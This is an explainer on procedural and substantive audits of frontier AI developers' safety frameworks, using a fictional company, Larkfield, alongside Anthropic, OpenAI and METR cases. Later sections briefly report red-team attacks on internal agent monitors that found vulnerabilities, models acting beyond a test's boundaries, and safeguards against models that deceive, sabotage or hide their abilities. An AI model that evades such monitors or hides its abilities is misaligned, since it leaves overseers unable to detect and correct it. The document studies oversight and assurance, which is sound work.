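# Procedural and substantive audits of frontier AI developers

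## What makes an audit of an AI developer procedural or substantive?

In a procedural audit, an independent reviewer checks whether a company that builds the most capable AI models followed the safety rules it published for itself. In a substantive audit, the reviewer judges whether the company's models, its safeguards or the rules themselves are good enough, by a standard the company did not write. A company can pass one and fail the other, for example by keeping every promise in a weak set of rules, or by building a safe model while skipping steps it had promised to take.

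Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. It counts companies that substantially extend an existing frontier model as well as those that train one from scratch. Legislators have mostly preferred measures that are easier to count, such as the computing power used in training, revenue or spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers under any of these definitions.

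### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, typically from chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

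Most frameworks are a series of conditional rules that start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, when it can give someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Capability evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must apply safeguards. These protect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) from theft and stop users from getting dangerous help, for example with filters. Decision rules cover difficult cases, especially what the company does when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Governance provisions set out who makes the decisions,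 who is told of breaches and how the company may change the framework.

METR found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. Seven companies committed to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability during testing.

The version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, and has since replaced, set out a detailed procedure. Staff had to make a full assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. They had to test versions of the model without its safety training, on the assumption that an attacker might steal the weights or get round the refusals.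 They then wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who managed the policy, decided whether the argument was sound. Before release, they had to share the decision with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. If the argument was not sound, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

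Real frameworks are long and full of exceptions, so a small invented one makes a better specimen. Larkfield is a fictional frontier developer whose framework consists of three promises:

1. **Testing.** Before releasing any new model, Larkfield will test that model for biological-weapons assistance, using the company's own test, which gives a score from 0 to 100.
2. **Safeguards.** If the model scores above 60, Larkfield will put two further safeguards in place before release: a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and staff review of any account that triggers the filter repeatedly.
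3. **Sign-off.** Larkfield will not release the model until its board of directors has received the score and a description of any further safeguards, and has approved the release in writing.

Larkfield's three promises do not specify how hard its testers must try to draw out what the model can do, or how often the filter must catch a dangerous request. They also do not explain why the threshold is 60 rather than 40, or make clear whether a retrained version of a model already on sale counts as new.

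### Why public documents are not enough

Suppose Larkfield releases a model and announces that it followed its framework. A customer or an official cannot tell from the announcement whether the test took place before or after release, whether the testers used the version that went on sale, or what information the directors had. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who implement a framework and essentially everyone else, including the company's own directors and senior managers. An audit can therefore be useful to them as well as to the public.

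Published test results are of limited help because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they rarely give the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how an attacker might use a model to make a pathogen would help the attacker. The wording of companies' safety frameworks is another problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. Even someone with full access to a company's files would struggle to show that it had broken such a promise.

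Much of what outsiders know about AI developers' lapses comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic (2026) includes the results of an October 2024 self-review in its log of policy updates. One round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these and two other shortfalls posed minimal risk. More recently, TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported the lapse in its headline from Anthropic's own risk report, and noted another incident that Anthropic had redacted. In both cases Anthropic chose what to disclose, and readers could not tell how complete the account was.

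### The four parts of an audit

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Assurance here means the degree of confidence an outsider is entitled to have in the auditor's conclusion.

An audit has four parts. The *subject* is what the auditor examines, such as a company's conduct over a year, a single model, a filter, or the framework as a document. The *criterion* is the rule or standard the auditor compares the subject against. The *evidence* is the material used to make that comparison, and the *conclusion* is the auditor's finding. In an audit of Larkfield's third promise, the subject would be the board's conduct before the latest release, and the criterion would be the text of the promise.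 The evidence would be the minutes, the papers sent to directors, and the dates on both. The conclusion might be that Larkfield kept part of its promise and broke the rest, because the board approved the release in writing two days before launch but had received only the score and no description of the filter.

An auditor who checks a company against "its own framework" has to specify which text that means, because there may be more than one. Anthropic brought five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor reviewing that period would have to match each decision to the version in force on that day. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for its legal duties. Its *voluntary commitments* page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible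 Scaling Policy, and an auditor could find that the company complied with one but not the other.

An audit is procedural if the auditor measures the developer against its own framework. It is substantive if the auditor measures the models, the safeguards or the framework against a standard that the developer did not set. Many substantive audits are adequacy assessments, in which the auditor asks whether a framework and its safeguards would reduce risk enough. Both kinds of audit can examine the same subject and use the same evidence. An auditor can use Larkfield's board minutes to check whether the directors approved a release, as the company had promised, and also to judge whether a ten-minute discussion among people with no training in biosecurity is a sensible way to make such a decision. Larkfield's framework does not address the second question, so the auditor needs a standard of good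 practice from elsewhere.

### Where the terms come from

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, Anthropic committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic said it expected to revise the exact list of commitments because nobody had yet carried out such a review for a policy of this type. The sentence about substantive outcomes remains in the May 2025 version and in version 3.4, from July 2026, although Anthropic rewrote nearly everything around it in between.

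Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now also provides for substantive audits. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its own assessment of how dangerous its models are. Outside reviewers may then comment publicly on the strength of the reasoning, the claims they disagree with and the overall level of risk. Anthropic calls this an experiment and has committed to much less than it has for the yearly procedural review. It must obtain a full external review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research or has dramatically sped it up, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the condition about the model as a very high bar. When TNW published its article, it reported that the Trust had not used its power to request a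 review.

Homewood and colleagues made the distinction in more general terms in May 2025. In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are adequate for the risks. Their compliance review is wider than the one Anthropic described because it covers the whole framework, not just the main procedural commitments. They prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" usually implies a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns how official and thorough the exercise is. A voluntary review or a statutory audit can use either the company's framework or something else as its criterion.

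A third pair of terms, from January 2026, does not line up with the other two, and readers who assume that it does will go wrong. For Brundage and colleagues, verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation means any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. These words describe what the auditor does. They leave open whose standard the auditor applies. Checking that Larkfield's board signed on the stated date is verification. Working out how often Larkfield's filter fails is evaluation. But the paper would have auditors evaluate a company's practices against its own stated policies as well as against regulations and the best practice of the industry, so evaluation in this sense can belong to either kind of audit. (The same authors grade audits by the confidence they warrant, in four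 AI Assurance Levels, which is a further question again.)

### Whose standard, and what evidence

Part of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one: whose criterion the auditor applies, and whether the evidence consists of existing records and documents or of fresh tests that the auditor runs or commissions. All four combinations of answers are possible, as Larkfield's case shows. People tend to picture a procedural audit as someone reading files and a substantive audit as someone testing a model, and those are perhaps the most natural combinations.

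| | Evidence from records and documents | Evidence from fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield's own framework is the criterion (procedural)** | The auditor compares the dates in the test log, the filter's launch record and the board minutes with the date of release. | The auditor runs Larkfield's test again on the released model, to see whether the score that went to the board was right. |
| **A standard from outside Larkfield is the criterion (substantive)** | A biosecurity specialist reads the framework and the test report, and judges whether 60 is a safe place for the threshold. | A government institute runs its own biological tests on the model and compares the results with a limit that Larkfield had no part in setting. |

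A procedural audit from records is the simplest kind to picture. It could find, as Anthropic did when checking itself, that a company finished its evaluations three days late. That finding required comparing a date with a deadline, which takes no knowledge of biology.

Repeating the tests can reveal failures that reading the minutes cannot. If Larkfield reported a score of 52 and the auditor gets 71, the company released a model without the safeguards that its second promise required. If the auditor also gets 52, Larkfield has kept its promise, but the result is still only as good as Larkfield's test. If the questions cover textbook knowledge, but lack of laboratory skill holds most would-be attackers back, the second 52 is no more informative about the danger than the first. The auditor has ruled out a false or careless report, but neither run of the test shows whether the model is safe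 to release.

Researchers have already made substantive judgements from documents. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies did not choose the criteria, and the researchers tested no models. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may not follow its framework in practice. A low score is therefore better evidence that a framework omits commitments than that the company's models are unsafe.

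METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the report and non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The finding is substantive because METR assessed the argument itself and did not need to show that Anthropic had broken a rule. It is limited to the quality of the argument and does not establish that the risk was high.

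The remaining combination, testing models against an outside standard, is probably what most people hope for from an audit, and it is the hardest to find in complete form. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test some models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But an agreed standard for judging the results is largely missing. Commenting on a proposed federal framework for the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that even chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The proposed remedy was for CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. If those companies shape the limit that results are judged against as well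 as the tests, it is unclear whether the standard would count as an outside one.

It can also be hard to tell which row of the table an audit belongs in, usually because of how a company has worded its framework. Larkfield's promises are easy to audit procedurally because they contain a number, a named filter and a signature. If Larkfield had promised "adequate safeguards", an auditor would have had to decide what was adequate before checking the promise. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds across the industry often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition behind them. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required testing to demonstrate that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to draw dangerous help from the model consistently. It specified no pass mark, on the grounds that the right one would depend on other things, such as the quality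 of the company's monitoring. Anthropic restricts its yearly review to "main procedural commitments", which may exclude most promises of this sort. A compliance review of the whole framework would include them, and the reviewer would then have to supply part of the standard that the company had left out.

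## How does an auditor check that a developer followed its own framework?

An auditor has to decide what would count as keeping each promise in the developer's framework, get records from inside the company, and compare the two. The first step is often the hardest because many of the promises are vague. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance for AI companies, so they wrote a detailed guide that adapts auditing practice from other industries. For each step, it gives options ranging from cheap and shallow to expensive and thorough.

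### Choosing a reviewer and opening the files

No existing kind of firm has every skill that a compliance review needs. Homewood and colleagues compared the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with AI evaluation firms, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. They rated the Big Four high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but have no experience of compliance reviews. To get both kinds of expertise, a company can have an accounting firm lead the review and subcontract an evaluation firm. Homewood and colleagues also warn of a conflict of interest if a reviewer does other paid work for the company, including model evaluations, so the subcontracted evaluation firm should not already be doing paid work for the company.

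The reviewer then needs information, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds. Structural information concerns how a company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management. Procedural information concerns how the company carries out those intentions, and includes internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. Operational information comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, for example by following one task from start to finish. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

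A reviewer with only structural information can confirm that a safety committee exists and met, but will probably miss a gap between policy and practice. Deeper access helps reviewers find some of these gaps but creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. A company can reduce these risks by logging every file the reviewers open, splitting access among them, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised reading room.

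Staff may withhold information in interviews because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain when a model ships. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help, though an auditor can rarely be sure how much people have held back.

### Turning promises into controls

The easiest way to assess compliance is to grade each promise in the framework as written, either pass or fail or on a scale that allows for partial compliance. Outsiders can easily match the results to the published text. But the reviewer has to interpret each vague phrase while grading, and another reviewer might interpret it differently.

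A control framework takes more preparation. For each promise, the company or a firm it hires writes down the outcome that must hold, then lists controls, which are specific steps that produce the outcome and leave evidence. Staff must have the controls running before the review starts. The reviewer tests a random selection for each outcome and notes any departures. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) remains accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the likely threats every quarter and meeting after each release.

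The third method is a process-maturity framework, which grades how well established a process is, usually on five levels. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. It is at the bottom level if it makes few or no forecasts, and at the third if it makes them consistently and managers use them in their decisions. The company complies if it reaches the target level it set, often the third. Homewood and colleagues think this is more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels when only the target level determines whether it complies.

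Controls are easiest to understand with a short framework, such as the three promises made by the fictional developer Larkfield. The second promise contains two safeguards, so it needs two rows.

| Larkfield's promise | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test any new model before release | The release system blocks a launch until the test log holds a score for that exact version | Test log, version numbers, release record |
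| If the score is above 60, have a filter in place before release | An engineer confirms that the filter is running on every service that offers the model, and signs a checklist | Signed checklist, switch-on times in the system logs, trial requests |
| If the score is above 60, have staff review accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly | The filter opens a case for each such account, and a named employee closes it | Record of blocked requests, list of cases, reviewers' notes |
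| Release only after the board has received the score and a description of the safeguards, and has approved in writing | The company secretary sends both papers with the approval form, and the release team cannot launch without the signed form | Board papers, minutes, dated form, interviews with directors |

Writing the controls involves choices. Larkfield's control adds the words "on every service that offers the model" to what the company promised. If the company had written a control that covered only its own app, it could have passed the audit while business customers used the model unfiltered. The company being audited usually writes the controls or pays for them, so the auditor should compare them with the published promise before testing whether the company followed them.

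### Three findings at Larkfield

Suppose a new Larkfield model scores 68, high enough to require the extra safeguards, and the company releases it on 12 March. The board papers of 5 March contain the score and a description of both safeguards. The minutes of 9 March record the directors' approval, the signed form has the same date, and two directors confirm in interviews that they received the papers. The auditor reports that Larkfield kept its third promise, though this does not show that the directors understood the papers.

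An engineer signed the checklist for the filter on 12 March, but the system logs show that the filter was then running only in Larkfield's own app. It did not start on the service for business customers until 3 April. For 22 days, those customers could use a model that had scored above the threshold but lacked the protection Larkfield had promised. This is a material deviation, meaning one serious enough that a reader of the audit report would need to know about it. If the company secretary had filed the approval form a day late, the auditor could have reported that in a private letter to management instead. An auditor who relied on the signed checklist without opening the logs would have recorded the filter as a success.

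The review of accounts leads to no finding at all. Over three months, 31 accounts triggered the filter more than once, and nine of them did so more than ten times. Staff reviewed seven accounts, all from those nine. If "repeatedly" means more than once, they missed 24 accounts. If it means more than twenty times, they may have missed none. Neither the framework nor Larkfield's internal manual gives a number, so the auditor reports that this promise is too vague to audit and asks the company to choose one. (Had staff reviewed nobody, while one account triggered the filter hundreds of times, the auditor could have found a breach on any sensible reading. Vague promises are seldom completely empty.)

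One of Anthropic's goals is an example of more exact wording. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) in its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The company graded its own work, but an outside auditor with access to both sets of results could check the comparison.

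### What happens after the review

A company can keep a compliance review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the steps it will take next. Secrecy is common in other industries. Nuclear operators, for example, do not publish the results of peer reviews by their industry body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but may disclose that a review happened. Confidentiality may let staff speak more freely, but outsiders learn almost nothing about compliance. Homewood and colleagues suggest having the reviewer write any public summary, to limit suspicion that the company has reported only the favorable findings.

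The company also has to decide whether to continue as planned after a bad result or delay certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed the problems in some or all areas. A commitment to delay means little unless the company names the areas and actions before the review begins. If the company can choose when to commission a review, it can wait for a favourable moment. If reviews have a fixed yearly date, staff may follow the framework more carefully just beforehand. Tying the review to a release means that staff take this extra care before the release, but it may delay the launch.

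Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions, shown here with a last row that applies each of them to Larkfield's late filter.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| **Information** | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
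| **Method** | Framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| **Disclosure** | The fact that a review took place | Overall result in public, summary in private to customers, industry bodies and government | Summary in public, detailed results in private |
| **Effect of a bad result** | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
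| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| **Larkfield's late filter** | Missed, since the board's papers are in order | Found if an engineer or a request ticket mentions it | Found in the system logs |

Homewood and colleagues judge that leading companies could manage either of the first two versions for a first review. The minimalist version, however, offers very little assurance. Accountants with almost no knowledge of frontier AI read high-level documents, and the public learns only that they have done so. Homewood and colleagues warn that a mistaken clean result can create a false sense of security, and this version seems the most likely to produce one.

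### What developers have promised, and what they have published

Very few developers have committed to an outside review of whether they follow their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues knew of two in May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati technology group G42. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls, which are only one part of a framework.

The companies' frameworks also describe few checks by their own staff. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, seven received 0% for internal audit, the in-house function that examines a company's controls and normally reports to its board. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice already found among its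 peers would score 75% for governance as a whole, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in the study. One explanation they offer is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, whereas methods of analysing AI risk are still under development. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its scores apply to an earlier version.

Outside assurance had a similar gap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers were commissioning tests of particular models and obtaining security certificates, but that there was little evidence that anyone was assuring their compliance with safety frameworks.

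No completed outside compliance review of a frontier developer's framework appears to be public. Anthropic promised in October 2024 to commission one roughly every year, so at least one should have taken place by now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning the review but not to publishing the result, whereas its full outside reviews of Risk Reports are meant to be public. The company's public log of policy updates up to May 2026 includes its 2024 self-review but no outside review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

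A team from METR is the closest thing to an auditor inside a frontier developer. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had begun giving the team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may then say whether it thought them justified.

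This goes well beyond a minimalist review of paperwork, and the team might well notice a broken commitment. But Anthropic describes the work as risk assessment, which is substantive. A procedural audit would require METR to report whether the company had kept each commitment in its policy, and the announcement doesn't include that task.

### Disputes over whether OpenAI followed its framework

Without an auditor, people argue about compliance in public, having seen different evidence. One such argument began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It applied the rating without definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold.

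OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work unaided for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report.

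An auditor could have asked for documents that outsiders could not see. Emails, drafts or decisions from before the launch might show that staff already read the rule as OpenAI later explained it, which would make the company's defence fairly strong. If the narrower reading first appeared alongside the model that benefited from it, a careful auditor would report it as a change to the rule, made at release. If the records did not settle the matter, the auditor would need a policy on ambiguity. Always accepting the developer's reading would make unclear drafting a reliable defence. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and an auditor could do the same, provided everyone knew this before the review.

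A second dispute, in July 2026, was more about facts. In an article on OpenAI's rogue models, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for large-scale internal use. Outsiders cannot observe how a developer uses a model internally, but an auditor could use system logs and interviews to establish which protections were running and when, much as Larkfield's auditor did with the filter.

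### Passing an audit of a weak framework

Suppose that after its bad result Larkfield raises the threshold from 60 to 70. A model that scores 68 now needs no filter, so the company can no longer violate its framework by installing one late. The next year's audit finds no violation, even though customers have less protection than before. A developer can also avoid violations by wording its commitments vaguely, since a promise to test "regularly" sets no deadline. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies are writing the standards against which others grade them, and that these standards are largely inadequate.

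The most important real case is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, the company would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

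Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, probably the situation that worries people most. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

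The company's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The company had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws, but it found that this had only partly worked out, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticized the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic could change it at any time. His later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker still, with nothing binding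 on the use of models inside the company.

Whoever is right, a finding of compliance could not show the change. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold before its safeguards were ready, with a competitor close behind, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back to earn that finding under the 2025 policy. Under version 3.4, it could release the model and earn the same finding, so long as it set out the risk in a Risk Report and explained why the benefits justified it. If the argument rested largely on the dangers that other companies' models already posed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the report.

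Anthropic's rewrite of its policy could have passed a procedural audit, because its rules for changing the policy cover who proposes a change, who approves it and when the new text appears, and an auditor could confirm each of these from records. The new policy also contains many commitments that a procedural audit could check. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports on schedule, share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, and update the board each quarter on reports of noncompliance. A company could keep all of these commitments and still go ahead with a model that the old policy would have stopped.

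Loosening a rule is sometimes reasonable, which makes the auditor's job harder. After its self-review found the three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In the same revision, it replaced a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation with a general one to match the effort that likely attackers would make. The new requirement may well be better, but it is harder to audit. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that 2024 revision, accepts that it is difficult to specify exact safeguards in advance, but argues that looser requirements make procedural checks very important. It also argues that the existing procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

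Even when a threshold is fixed, deciding whether a model has crossed it can come to depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A procedural auditor could verify that the right people had made the determination at the right time without learning whether it was correct.

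### Exposing weak and vague promises

The simplest partial remedy for some of these problems is publication of the frameworks, which California requires of large developers. Outsiders can then criticise a weak framework without waiting for an audit, as they did with Anthropic's. But publication does little if competitors' frameworks are just as weak and customers do not mind.

Lawmakers can also require frameworks to cover certain subjects, so that a developer cannot pass the audit by leaving out an awkward one. If the law requires a capability threshold but doesn't set its level, Larkfield can still choose 70. If the law specifies how strict the threshold must be, the auditor is applying a standard from outside the company, and that part of the audit becomes substantive.

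A requirement to report changes would address Larkfield's trick more directly. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions, and noted that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. Anthropic does publish a change log. An auditor could also measure the year's conduct against both last year's text and the current one. The auditor would then report that Larkfield complied with the current threshold of 70 but would have broken the earlier threshold of 60. This is still a procedural audit, because the company set both thresholds, but it lets readers see that the standard has changed.

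Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer list every commitment that needs a more exact definition. They also suggest replacing optional clauses with conditions. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may also solicit" advice from outside experts, when it could have named the circumstances that would oblige it to ask. An audit report that counted the promises kept, broken and too vague to test would remove much of the reward for vagueness, because "repeatedly" would be recorded as a gap in Larkfield's record instead of being left out. The count would have to be public to have that effect, but the yearly review that Anthropic has promised does not have to be published.

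## How does an auditor judge whether the models and safeguards are safe enough?

A substantive auditor starts with a possible harm, estimates how likely it is with the safeguards in place, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. The auditor can use the developer's framework to see what the company thinks is dangerous, but must judge the risk independently.

Suppose Larkfield has learned from turning on its filter late. Its next model scores 74 on the company's biological-weapons test, above the raised threshold of 70. The filter runs on every service from the first day, and staff review every account that triggers it more than three times. The directors approve the release in writing after receiving the score and a description of both safeguards. A procedural auditor finds no deviation, but a substantive auditor still has to define the harm, choose tests, obtain access, draw out the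 model's full ability, test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and compare that risk with a limit.

### From a harm to an estimate of risk

"Biological misuse" is too broad to measure, so the auditor needs to specify who might cause the harm, what they already know, how they would use the model and how bad the result would be. For Larkfield, the auditor picks an attack by someone with basic scientific training who uses the public service and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A government weapons laboratory would want different help from a model, so that threat would need different tests. Any single definition leaves out many risks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of sensitive data or tampering with it, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

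The tests should measure how much the model helps with whatever is hardest for this kind of attacker. Larkfield's own test is a set of written questions. The auditor might add an exercise in which people with basic training attempt harmless stand-in tasks, with half the people using the model and half working without it. The difference between the two groups' results would indicate the potential harm more directly than a score on the written questions. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user with a question would. Such tests miss much of what a model can do when it has software tools and hours to work.

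The auditor next checks elicitation. Larkfield's testers asked each question once. When the auditor gives the model search tools and several attempts at each question, the score rises from 74 to 88. Larkfield has not broken its first promise, but the auditor needs the higher score because a determined attacker would also try more than once.

To measure a model's underlying capability, the auditor needs a version that does not refuse. For its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cybersecurity tests lower a model's safeguards for this purpose, so the results do not describe how the public version ordinarily behaves. These tests can also be hazardous. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the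 intended boundaries of a test.

The auditor then tests the safeguards on the version that customers use, checking how often the filter misses a disguised request, whether someone can find a trick that works every time, and whether the filter runs everywhere. Larkfield's late filter was a failure of coverage. So was the lapse TNW reported at Anthropic, where filters were off for some contractors' chats for eleven months. An auditor testing the ordinary public service during those months could have found the filters working well.

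Auditors also need to test a company's internal safeguards by attacking them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Estimating the remaining risk means combining the test results with facts about the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year with access to Larkfield's model seriously attempt an attack, and that the safeguards fail to stop one in ten of them from getting help. Without AI, each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. With the model's help, it has six. The yearly chance of an attack that the model assisted is then about

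20 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

Some of those attacks would have succeeded anyway, so the risk that the model adds is slightly smaller:

20 × 0.1 × (0.006 − 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%.

Tests can help the auditor estimate how often the safeguards fail and, less directly, how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, but not how many people will try. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the chance of an assisted attack ranges from about 0.1% to 11%. An honest auditor would report that range and explain which inputs were measured and which were matters of judgement.

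### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | That a safeguard fails, whenever the auditor gets past it | How dangerous the model would be if every safeguard failed |
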